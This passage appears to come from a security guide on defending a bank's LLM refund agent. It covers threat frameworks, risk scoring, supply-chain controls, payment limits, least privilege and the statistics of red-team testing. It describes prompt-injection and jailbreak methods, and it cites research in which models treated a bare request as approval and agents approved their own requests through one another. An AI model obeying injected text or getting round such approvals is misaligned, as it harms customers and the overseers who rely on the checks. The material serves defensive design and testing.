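| Cisco | By the attacker's objective | Threats to tools and agents | A full set of matching controls |

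Chang and colleagues also compare Cisco's framework with its rivals in a table with seven dimensions, including lifecycle scope, supply chain and the use of several agents or tools. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven. NIST's gets one "Yes" and six "Partial", and ATLAS gets one "Yes", two "Partial" and four "No". Cisco is assessing its own product here. It chose the dimensions, several of which repeat the framework's design principles, and an appendix explains the ratings in general terms without a scoring rule.

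At least one of the table's ratings was doubtful from the start. ATLAS gets a "No" for multiple agents and tools, but MITRE had added techniques for agents in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report. Cunningham and Dotter describe further additions since then. A fairer criticism, made in the appendix, is that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and so may be slow to add new ones.

The bank could sensibly use STRIDE for the drawing, ATLAS for attacks on the model and its tools, and the other two to check for gaps, though none of the four measures how much a wrong refund matters.

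### Ranking by likelihood and impact

The bank may identify forty threats but have time to deal with only ten. Teams usually choose by rating each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplying the two ratings, and starting with the highest scores.

These numbers are ranks, which show order but not size, so multiplying them can mislead. Suppose the bank expects six undeserved refunds a year at $200 each. It rates the likelihood 5 and the impact 2, for a score of 10. It also expects a leak of all account records about once in twenty years, at a cost of $20 million. It rates that likelihood 2 and the impact 5, also for a score of 10. The two threats rank equally, but the refunds cost an average of $1,200 a year and the leak $1 million, over 800 times as much.

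Assessors also disagree about how likely a threat is. A security engineer who has watched agents fail may rate prompt injection 4 for likelihood, while a product owner who has never seen an attack rates it 2, which halves the score. Huang and colleagues likewise complain that, with existing methods, different assessors may read the same evidence differently and nobody can reproduce the result.

Scores can still be good enough for a first sort. For the threats near the top, the bank should replace the scores with estimates in real units, such as "between 6 and 60 wrong refunds a year, at up to $200 each". People who disagree about an estimate like this can see where they differ, and they can use a test or a year of records to check who was closer.

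### Scoring from evidence in the repository

Huang and colleagues try to remove the assessor's opinion at a different point. Their method applies fixed rules to files in a project's code repository, so anyone who starts with the same scores gets the same result.

An assessor first scores each control from 0 to 3 against a written scale. For limits on how often a user may call the system, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer organisation, and 3 a limit that adapts to use. The method lists the files that count as evidence for each control. If the files are missing or don't show that the control is in place, the control scores 0.

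The next step combines controls into mitigations, the defences that ATLAS lists against each technique. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, and others can substitute for one another. The mitigation's strength is the score of its weakest mandatory control or its strongest substitute, whichever is lower. Suppose a mitigation for the bank's agent requires access control (which scores 2) and either a rate limit (0) or abuse detection (1). The mandatory control scores 2 and the best substitute scores 1, so the mitigation's strength is 1.

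The last step gives each attack technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the controls leave the attack most achievable. Huang and colleagues divide a technique's mitigations into core ones, which block the attack itself, and optional ones, which add further protection. If k is the strength of the weakest core mitigation and o that of the weakest optional one, their rules amount to

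feasibility = max(3 − k, 2 − o).

One missing core mitigation therefore puts the technique at level 3, whatever else the developers have done. If the bank's mitigation above is core, with k = 1, the technique is at level 2 or higher. An adaptive rate limit would raise the mitigation's strength to 2 and could bring the technique down to level 1.

They applied this to five open-source projects, using the 15 of their 62 controls that can be checked in a public repository and the 54 ATLAS techniques that those controls affect. KServe, vLLM and TorchServe run models, Ultralytics does image recognition, and Cassava is a small example project that classifies leaves. A summary index multiplies each technique's feasibility by its impact and adds up the results. They couldn't tell from public code how much harm a successful attack would do, so they set every impact to 2, which gives the index a range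 of 0 to 324.

They then recalculated everything with up to eight controls per project set to 3, including version pinning, vulnerability scanning and an SBOM.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at level 3, before | Techniques at level 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
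| Cassava | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The index fell by 7% to 18%, but the worst case stayed the same because every project still had techniques at level 3. Those techniques depend on other controls, such as access control and abuse detection, which the recalculation did not change.

Huang and colleagues assumed most of these score changes, entering higher scores without anyone having improved the five projects. They had also proved that a higher control score can never raise a feasibility level, so the index could only fall or stay the same. The experiment shows how far the index falls under their rules, but it gives little evidence of whether the projects would be harder to attack.

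In a smaller test using real changes, Huang and colleagues copied KServe and vLLM and added an SBOM generator and an automatic scan with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for weaknesses. In each copy, one technique out of 54 moved from level 1 to level 0, which would lower KServe's index from 198 to 196 and vLLM's from 232 to 230. The method does respond to real engineering work, but these two common measures hardly affected the result.

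Scoring still requires people to read the files, and they don't always agree. A second assessor scored KServe and vLLM separately and gave the same score as the first in 18 of 30 cases (60%). In 11 of the other 12, the scores differed by one level. The exception was vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. Huang and colleagues expect such differences to have little effect on the results. That seems optimistic at the bottom of the scale, because a mandatory control that drops from 1 to 0 can move a technique straight to level 3.

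The rules also involve judgements about whether one control can substitute for another. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements. When they let any control substitute for any other, the index fell by 10% to 23%. They recommend recording such choices in a versioned file with the reasons for each change, which may be the most useful idea for the bank. The bank could rerun the rules after every code change and see which missing control keeps a technique at level 3.

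The method doesn't estimate probabilities, as its designers say. At level 3 an attack isn't necessarily likely, and at level 0 it could still succeed. A strong message filter and a weak one could get the same control score, just as they could have the same entry in the bank's risk register. The bank would have to test the filters to tell them apart.

### Choosing controls and writing the requirement

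Controls are most effective at points many attacks must pass through. MITRE (2026) looked for these chokepoints in its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without constant human oversight, by mapping attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques. At the bank, every refund goes through the refund function, whether the instruction came from a message, an attachment or a payment reference. A check inside that function covers all three routes, so it deserves priority over an inbox filter, which covers only one.

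Some of the risk remains in the model, and this is where "must resist prompt injection" needs rewriting. The new version has to state a harmful result, the attacker's access, a maximum rate, a confidence level and an owner:

> When an attacker has an ordinary customer account and knows the agent's instructions, no more than 1% of his hostile messages shall result in a refund of a fee he owed. The independent validator shall show this with 95% confidence before each release. The data scientist owns this requirement.

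The 1% maximum is based on the loss the risk owner will accept. With 100 hostile messages a month and $200 at stake in each, a rate of 1% costs the bank about $200 a month. If the risk owner would accept only $50, the maximum is 0.25%. The data scientist has to fix the agent when it fails, but has no say in the maximum.

The confidence level makes an agent less likely to pass by luck. The validator uses the test results to compute an upper bound on the attack success rate, with a method that gives a correct bound in 95% of repeated tests, and compares that bound with the 1% limit. If 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the observed rate is only 0.5%, but the bound is slightly above 1%, so the agent narrowly fails.

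Specifying the attacker's access is just as important. If the requirement didn't say that the attacker knows the instructions, a team could test with people who had never seen them and accurately report a low rate of successful attacks. The requirement should also define the harmful result by what happened to the money. An agent that promises a refund but never issues it has a different problem, which may need a separate requirement from the bank.

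### Hard limits and measured rates

A requirement can include the word "never" when ordinary code makes the decision from facts it can check, as the refund function does with its $200 limit. A single refund of $200.01 violates the requirement, however many other refunds were correct.

For code this simple, the bank can ask for a proof. Huang and colleagues checked their own rules with a solver, a program that searches all permitted inputs for one that breaks a stated property. It found no counterexample in 302 searches. An engineer could likewise use a solver to look for any amount, including a negative or blank one, that makes the refund function pay out more than $200. The proof would cover only that function, so if the agent could also issue goodwill credits through another one, the limit would need to apply there too.

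No one can prove that the model is secure. Vassilev and colleagues point out that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with formal security proofs, whereas the widely used machine learning algorithms have none. Developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. If the bank required that no message ever mislead the model, a test could show that the agent fails the requirement but never that it meets it, since the next message might mislead the model. If the requirement instead sets a maximum rate at which messages may mislead the model, the validator can measure that rate.

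The bank can often move part of a requirement from the model into code. An undeserved refund could be for a fee that the bank never charged or for one that the customer owed. The refund function can check the bank's records and refuse the first kind every time. The second kind requires judging whether the customer's story justifies an exception. The bank wanted a language model for that judgement, so only this part needs a measured rate.

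These are the main requirements for the agent:

| Harmful result | Attacker's access | Limit | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refund exceeds $200 or the fee actually charged | Full control of what the model writes | Never | Proof, plus tests at the boundary | Software engineer |
| The agent opens an account other than that of the customer in the conversation | Full control of what the model writes | Never | Tests of the permissions behind the login | Solution architect |
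| Refunds total more than $2,000 in an hour without a person's approval | Any number of stolen customer accounts | Never | Proof or tests of the counter | Software engineer |
| A model file or library runs in service without approval | Control of the supplier's download site | Never | Attempts to install an altered file | Operations engineer |
| The agent refunds a fee that the customer owed | A customer account and the agent's instructions | At most 1% of hostile messages, with 95% confidence | Measured rate | Data scientist |
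| The agent gives an honest customer a fraudster's account number to pay into | Text in an attachment or payment reference | At most 0.1% of hostile texts, with 95% confidence | Measured rate | Data scientist |

For the first two rows, testers should assume that the attacker completely controls the model. The limits then hold however badly the model behaves, and the team doesn't have to retest them every time it changes the model. The last two rows concern the same weakness, but the maximum rate is ten times lower for false account numbers because a customer could lose thousands of dollars in one payment.

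The 1% requirement depends on a guess about how many hostile messages attackers will send, so the hourly cap limits the damage if that guess is wrong. If attackers send 10,000 hostile messages in a month instead of 100, an agent that meets the requirement could still lose $20,000. The cap would have reduced the weekend fraudster's $720,000 to at most $120,000 over the same 60 hours.

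## Building the limits into data, code and permissions

The $200 limit protects the bank only while the refund function contains the code that the bank reviewed. Someone who can alter that function, or a library it calls, can remove the limit without sending the agent a message. The bank therefore has to protect the data, model and code while building and deploying the system, and then restrict what the running agent can do.

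### One version from data to deployment

Suppose the bank is preparing version 7 of the agent. It downloads an open model and retrains it on 20,000 old customer conversations.

The data engineer first records the provenance of each batch of conversations, meaning where it came from, who has changed it and when. She then looks for signs of tampering. If 300 of the conversations come from accounts opened in the same week, and all 300 end in a refund, a group of fraudsters may have written them to teach the model to grant refunds. The NIST publication *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) recommends both steps, and also recommends noting which data have no known origin. A complete record doesn't make the data trustworthy, since a real customer can write a hostile message. But if the bank discovers the fraud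 months later, the record shows which versions of the model learned from those 300 conversations.

Training takes place on machines that can't reach the internet or the bank's live systems, so an attacker's program hidden in a training library can't send the conversations out. The finished model needs the same care as the data, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model. Lai and Spring reason that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights.

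Opening a model file in Python's pickle format can run an attacker's program. The safetensors format holds only the model's weights and a description of their layout, so the program that loads it has nothing to execute. Booth and colleagues ask developers only to consider safe formats and give the task low priority, which seems too low for a team that downloads models from strangers. They give high priority to scanning such models, but a scanner has to recognise hostile code, while a safe format has no place for it. Neither measure reveals whether someone has retrained the model to misbehave.

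After training, a program computes a hash of the model file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The bank signs the hash with a private key. Before the live server loads the model, it computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key, so it rejects an altered file. The private key has to stay off the training machines, or an intruder there could sign a different model. A valid signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the model learned from the 300 false conversations.

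The software bill of materials (SBOM) for version 7 lists every library with its exact release, the downloaded model with its supplier and hash, the batches of conversations, and the training software. An SBOM does not prevent attacks by itself, which is consistent with its small effect in the rule-based assessment. But when a maintainer announces that one release of the attachment library contained malicious code, the bank can search its SBOMs to find every version of the agent that includes that release.

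A dependency scanner automates that search by comparing the SBOM with public records of known vulnerabilities. It can't detect a malicious update that nobody has reported yet, so the bank also pins each library to one release and its hash. An update from a maintainer's stolen account is then not installed until an engineer chooses to install it. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review the pending updates often.

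Version 7's code, written instructions for the agent and list of permissions all sit in one repository, and a second person must approve every change. Review matters as much for the instructions as for the code, because one altered sentence can change which fees the agent refunds. Code written by an AI tool gets the same review. Booth and colleagues make no distinction between human and AI authors, and CIS and SAFECode (2026), two software security organisations, take the same position in their joint guide to assessing development practices.

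Passwords and keys stay out of the repository. A separate store gives each service a credential that expires quickly, and a scanner searches development machines for credentials left in plain text. The model never receives credentials, because a customer may be able to make the model repeat anything in its input.

The bank also keeps version 6 ready to run, with its model, instructions, code and libraries. If an engineer restored only the old model and kept the new instructions, customers would be using an untested combination. Booth and colleagues advise organisations to set the criteria for a rollback in advance and to consider how they would work without the model. For the bank, that means having employees who can still process refunds. A rollback doesn't disable a stolen password, so the bank has to replace it separately.

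### NIST's profile for generative AI

Most of these controls appear in the publication by Booth and colleagues, which NIST numbers SP 800-218A. It extends the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's general set of practices for producing software with fewer vulnerabilities. Ordinary development separates code, which engineers can read and review, from the data that the code processes. A model blurs that line, because its data shape its behaviour and nobody can review the weights as an engineer reviews code. The profile therefore adds AI-specific advice to many existing tasks, plus six tasks that SSDF version 1.1 lacks:

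- monitor development environments continuously for suspicious behaviour
- protect training and testing data from unauthorised access and changes
- protect model weights and configuration settings in the same way
- analyse data for poisoning and tampering before using it
- track where the data came from
- include adversarial samples, such as known attacks, in training and testing data

In the profile, Booth and colleagues rate the first four as high priority and the last two as medium. They drew on NIST's research and a workshop with practitioners. They give no figures for how often each kind of attack happens or how much each task reduces it. The ratings are informed judgement, and Booth and colleagues invite organisations to change them.

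The profile addresses companies that produce models, companies that build systems around them, and buyers of those systems. It doesn't assign the tasks among them. Booth and colleagues leave that to an agreement in which the buyer specifies who performs each task and how that party will demonstrate it. Suppose a smaller bank buys the finished refund agent. The agreement could divide the work like this:

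| Matter | Model producer | System builder (the bank) | Buyer (the smaller bank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records its origin and checks it for poisoning | Does the same for its 20,000 conversations | Asks which data have no known origin |
| Model file | Signs it and publishes the hash | Verifies and scans it, then signs the retrained version | Verifies the signature on delivery |
| Surrounding code | Documents how to load and use the model safely | Reviews the code, pins libraries and supplies the SBOM | Puts its security requirements in the contract |
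| Weaknesses found later | Accepts reports and issues a corrected model | Retests after each change and keeps an earlier version | Reports problems and can work without the agent |

The bank is partly a model producer because it retrained the model. It may also have no contract with the original model's publisher. If so, it has to do the producer's checks itself where it can, and record what it couldn't check.

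NIST released the final profile on July 26, 2024. Its page for the *Secure Software Development Framework*, updated on April 13, 2026, still lists the profile as final and mentions no replacement. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) published a draft revision of the underlying framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, in December 2025, and NIST planned to finish it by March 31, 2026. The draft adds one practice for improving security processes over time and another for reliable software updates. The April page still lists version 1.1 as final, so a contract that cites the SSDF should state the version. According to *COSAiS Use Cases*, NIST also plans to map its general catalogue of security controls to the profile, which would help organisations that already follow the catalogue.

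Booth and colleagues exclude deployment and operation from their profile, so a team could complete every task in it and still give the agent a login with access to all the bank's accounts.

### Putting the refund limits in the payment service

The earlier requirement let the agent issue up to $2,000 of refunds an hour without a person's approval. A fraudster could still take $120,000 in the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, so the bank lowers the cap to $2,000 a day across all the agent's refunds.

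Suppose a developer writes both limits into the agent's instructions, telling it never to refund more than $200 at once or $2,000 a day. The daily cap would fail even if every customer were honest and the model always followed its instructions, because each conversation starts afresh and the model has no record of what it refunded to earlier customers. The $200 limit would fail whenever a customer convinced the model that his case was an exception. It might also fail if he asked for a $500 fee back in three parts, each under $200.

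Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a rule that existed only as an instruction. Three language models were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation on a computer, such as deleting a protected file. They then judged 150 cases, five times each. Together, they permitted most of the dangerous operations. One model treated a bare request to carry out the operation as the required approval. The models also often gave different decisions on repeats of the same case.

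Jing then placed checks outside the model. They reduced successful attacks from nearly all to fewer than one in ten, but wrongly refused about one harmless task in nine. A large part of the final improvement came from a sandbox, an operating-system barrier that limits which files and functions a program can reach. Jing designed both the defence and the test, and the cases involve computer commands instead of refunds, so the rates don't carry over to the bank, though the failure of the written rule probably does. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, attacked customer-service agents with rules on matters such as refund eligibility. Their attacking program selected its arguments based on those rules, which worked better than standard tricks such as emotional manipulation. Simple defences gave some protection but not enough.

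The bank's version of an outside check is in the payment service, the ordinary program that moves the money. The model can only submit a request that names a fee. The service then does the following:

1. It takes the customer's identity from the login session and ignores any identity the model supplies.
2. It confirms that the bank charged this fee to this customer and has not already refunded any of it.
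3. It refuses any amount above the fee or above $200.
4. It adds the amount to the agent's refunds over the preceding 24 hours and holds the request for an employee if the total would exceed $2,000.
5. It pays the money into the account that the fee came from.

The second check stops the customer who asks for $500 in three parts. The fifth removes a choice that an attacker could exploit: if the request has no field for a destination, the model can't choose where the refund goes. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, includes a scenario in which someone tries to redirect a refund, and it tests whether the money follows an authorised path.

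The daily cap is easy to program badly. Suppose the agent has refunded $1,800 and two requests for $200 arrive at once. If the service checks both requests against the $1,800 total before adding either, each appears to fit and the agent pays out $2,200. The service has to check the total and add the new amount as a single operation that no other request can interrupt. It counts refunds over the previous 24 hours rather than by calendar date, because a fraudster could otherwise take $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after.

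The cap also lets attackers delay honest customers' refunds. Ten fraudulent refunds of $200 use it up, and everyone else then waits for an employee. The bank could add a lower cap per customer, which would force the fraudster to use more stolen accounts. Slow refunds are still less harmful to a bank than unlimited ones.

### Why permissions come before filters

A filter checks the wording of a message, which attackers can change. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to keep the model from obeying it. A permission check examines the action instead, so it also works against a poisoned model or an honest mistake. Jing adds that an action can be dangerous even when every input is trustworthy, and an input filter would miss such a case.

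Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. For the account lookup, the bank replaces the login that opens every account with a read-only credential issued for one conversation. The credential identifies the logged-in customer and expires when the conversation ends. If the model queries another customer's account, the database rejects the query. A filter that caught 99% of attempts to reach other accounts would still leave a chance of a $20 million leak. The narrow credential blocks all such attempts, provided the login system identifies the customer correctly.

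Filters are still useful because they can reduce the number of hostile messages that reach the model, and they may help with harms that no permission check can detect, such as a rude or misleading reply. But a team with one week before release should spend it on the credential.

### Approval for costly actions

Some legitimate actions, such as refunds beyond the daily cap, are too risky to leave to the agent. The payment service holds them until an employee approves them. The employee should see the customer, fee and amount from the bank's records. If the screen showed only the model's summary, a fraudster who had misled the model would mislead the employee too.

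An approval has to apply to one exact action and work only once. Jing's first implementation checked a description of the approved action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file, then swap in another. A later version let attackers reuse old approvals. Design review had missed these two faults and two others, and Jing found all four by running attacks. At the bank, the same faults would let someone turn an approved refund of $20 into one of $200, or submit the same approval ten times.

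Too many requests for approval make each one less useful. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them, and of attackers who deceive the approver. The bank should therefore ask for approval only above the cap. It also shouldn't hand the decision to a second AI agent that the first one can write to. Agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another, according to an industry analysis that Jing cites.

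### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Permissions limit the damage from a misled agent. Some designs also try to stop hostile text from deciding what the agent does.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simple design called plan-then-execute. The agent writes its whole plan before it reads any outside data, and cannot change the plan afterward. If a customer asks for an explanation of a charge, the plan might be to look up the charge, read the payment reference and write a reply. An instruction in the payment reference to issue a refund cannot add that step to the plan. Text in the reference could still put false information into the reply. The design also suits only tasks whose steps are predictable.

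Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a more flexible system called FIDES. It labels every piece of data, and one of the labels marks the data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text under a name such as "email 1". The planner, the model that chooses the actions, receives only the name. It can pass the stored text to another tool without reading it, or have a second model summarise it. The second model can't use tools, and FIDES stores its summary with the same untrusted label.

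Sometimes the planner has to read the text before it can decide what to do. FIDES allows this, but then labels the whole conversation untrusted. Before each important action, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy, such as one that forbids bank transfers in an untrusted conversation.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. In the attack runs, the data contained instructions from an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. The comparison was a basic planner that reads everything directly. Both used GPT-4o, an old model by now. The last column is the plain average of the four settings:

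| Design | Successful attacks | Banking tasks completed without attack | All tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 98.8% | 84% |
| Basic planner with policy checks | 0 | 37.5% | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 65.0% | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 52.5% | 50% |

The policy checks account for the zeros, but they also make the basic planner less useful. Hiding the untrusted text recovers some of that usefulness. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same checks. Its completion rate is still 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected planner's.

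A stronger model narrows the gap in some settings. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. Banking has less room for improvement. In about 44% of its tasks, the right action depends on the contents of outside data, as when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The policy is supposed to block most of those tasks, which limits completion to about 56%, and GPT-4o was already close to that.

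Two choices in the experiment made a result of zero successful attacks more likely. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack through it, so they knew in advance where attacks would come from. The bank has no such list, and if its architect forgets to mark payment references as untrusted, the policy will let instructions in them through. The benchmark's scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, which Costa and colleagues removed after inspection because they involved, for example, messages that the policy allowed. That is reasonable, but the zero then means only that no attack broke the policy, and a poor policy could achieve the same result by allowing harmful actions.

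*SPA* (2026) reports a later system that combines a fixed plan with similar checks on trust, also tested on AgentDojo. In its most useful configuration without those checks, the system completed 53% of tasks, and four attacks succeeded, all of them in banking. With the checks on, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29% of tasks, often because the checks stopped it when the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that accepted only trusted data. Whether blocking those four attacks justifies losing nearly half the completed tasks depends on what each attack could cost. The bank could reasonably leave the checks off for refunds of up to $200 under a daily cap, but it should probably turn them on for an agent that transfers savings and accept that employees will do more of the work.

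These designs also depend on the pipeline controls. Costa and colleagues assume that the model, its instructions and its tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Jing excludes supply-chain attacks. An attacker who replaced a library in the payment service could remove both the $200 limit and the label checks.

FIDES trusts the user and distrusts the data, which suits an assistant that reads its owner's email better than it suits the refund agent. The bank can still use it against hostile attachments and payment references. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the second model return only a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list, though they didn't test this. The second model could then classify an attachment as "receipt", "bank letter" or "other", and the planner would never see a sentence the sender wrote.

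But the person asking the bank for a refund may be the attacker. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents with a dishonest caller whose request the agent may have to refuse or pass to an employee. If the bank marked every customer message as untrusted and banned refunds after untrusted text, the agent could never refund anything, so it has to decide whether to believe the customer. The payment service limits how much a wrong decision can cost, but the bank needs tests to measure how often the agent decides wrongly.

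## Measuring how often the defences fail

The bank allows at most 1% of hostile messages to win a refund of a fee the customer owed, and the independent validator has to show with 95% confidence that version 7 stays within that limit. She sends hostile messages to a test copy of the agent and counts the undeserved refunds. She then has to infer from that count how often hostile messages she did not send would succeed.

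### What to settle before counting

Testers can greatly change an attack success rate without changing the system. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study of two ways to get harmful answers from Llama 2, an open model. Generation exploitation, which varies the model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests. GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to each request, succeeded on 31%. But the study's researchers sampled 392 answers per request for generation exploitation and judged the most harmful-looking one, while for GCG they judged a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The paper concludes that the two percentages can't show which method works better.

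The validator therefore writes down what she will count before she sends the first message:

| What to settle | Entry for version 7 |
|---|---|
| Attempt | One hostile message, sent once in a new conversation |
| Harmful result | The payment service refunds a fee that the test customer owed |
| Attacks | 300 messages, picked at random from a collection by writers who have a customer account and know the agent's instructions |
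| System | Version 7's model, instructions, code and libraries, with the settings it will have in service |
| Judge | The payment service's records, compared with the fees the validator set up in the test accounts |

An attacker who rewords his message after each refusal needs a separate test.

Published results often don't make clear what counts as one attempt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. According to the card, 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 altogether, but the card doesn't state how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts will produce a harmful answer within five tries, but not how often a user sending those prompts would receive one.

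Researchers also often leave the harmful result undefined. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the program that scored the answers determine what was harmful.

Some test sets also include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Answering such requests raises a model's attack success rate but doesn't make the model unsafe. A test message about a fee the bank charged by mistake would inflate the bank's figure in the same way, because the agent should refund that fee.

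The collection of attacks limits what any result can prove. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, points out that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on failures in service unless there is reason to think the test messages resemble real ones. An agent could resist every attack in the collection and still give in to almost every real fraudster. Kaur compared two public attack sets with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the attacks were very different from the queries. But most of those queries were ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the sets resemble real attacks. The bank can improve its own collection by adding the hostile messages that earlier versions of its agent received.

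Settings affect some measures more than others. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with randomness.

Government guidance covers only part of this. *Best Practice* (2026) is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and write a full protocol, but it leaves out red-team testing and the interpretation of results. It builds on AI 800-2, a draft about benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until March 31, 2026.

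### From a count to an upper bound

Suppose none of the 300 messages obtains a refund. The observed rate is 0%, but a weak agent could have been lucky. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells nothing about the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

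upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this gives 0.99%, so version 7 just meets its requirement. It would still have passed with 299 clean attempts, but not with 298. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The number of attempts a test needs rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm. The bank allows a rate of only 0.1% for replies that give a customer a fraudster's account number, and showing that the rate is lower takes 2,995 attempts without a failure. Showing a rate below 0.001% would take almost 300,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. No practical number of test messages could rule out a leak of all the bank's account records, which is a good reason to rely on a credential that gives access to only one account.

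An agent can also pass after some attacks have succeeded, if the test is long enough. With k successes in n attempts, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer successes would have a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. This is the Clopper-Pearson method, and statistical software solves the equation for p. For the 1% limit, it gives these test lengths:

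| Successful attacks | Attempts needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 4 | 913 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

The validator has to choose a row before she starts. If she plans 299 attempts but extends the test to 473 after seeing one success, an agent with a true rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of about 5%. Each further extension would raise that chance again.

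An upper bound is enough to decide whether the agent meets a limit. To estimate losses, the risk owner also needs a lower bound, so the validator computes a two-sided interval. Three successful attacks in 300 attempts give an observed rate of 1% and a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the agent receives 100 hostile messages a month and each successful one would lose $200, the expected loss could be from about $40 to $580 a month.

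The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the probability that version 7 meets its limit. That probability also depends on what the bank believed beforehand. Kaur shows how a result should change such beliefs. Suppose the risk owner considers true rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. A clean result in 300 attempts is only 0.22 times as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, since (0.99/0.995)^300 = 0.22, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 18%. If the choice were between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would lower the probability of the higher rate only to 46%.

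A single successful attack can even be reassuring. An agent that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 attempts, so one failure is evidence that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%.

### When the attacks resemble one another

These calculations all assume that the attempts are independent, which they would not be if the 300 messages were 30 attacks in ten wordings each. An agent that resists "my late mother always handled this account" in one wording will probably resist it in the other nine, so those nine add little information.

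Statisticians describe the similarity by a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the result for one wording tells nothing about the others and 1 if all ten always have the same result. With m wordings per attack, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of attempts is the actual number divided by the design effect. If the validator assumes a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and her 300 attempts count as about 55. Putting 55 into the formula for a clean result raises the upper bound from 1% to about 5.3%, far above the limit.

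This adjustment is approximate. The design effect corrects a variance, and Kaur warns against treating the effective number as a real count of attempts. A beta-binomial model, which gives each attack its own success rate, is more exact. With the same correlation, its upper bound is about 3.4%. If the ten wordings were perfect copies, the validator would have only 30 attempts and a bound of 9.5%. Version 7 fails the requirement in all three calculations.

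The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption that can't be checked if no attack succeeds. Every wording then has the same outcome, so the data can't show whether successes would have come in clusters. The validator could use the correlation from an earlier version that did fail, or report the bound for several correlations.

Adding more wordings of the same attacks hardly helps. With 100 wordings of each of the 30 attacks, the validator would send 3,000 messages, but at a correlation of 0.5 they would give only as much information as 59 independent messages. She would learn much more from 300 different attacks.

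Treating test items as a sample from a larger population is fairly new in language-model testing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asked researchers to treat evaluations as experiments and their questions as a sample from an unseen population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published as NIST AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been included.

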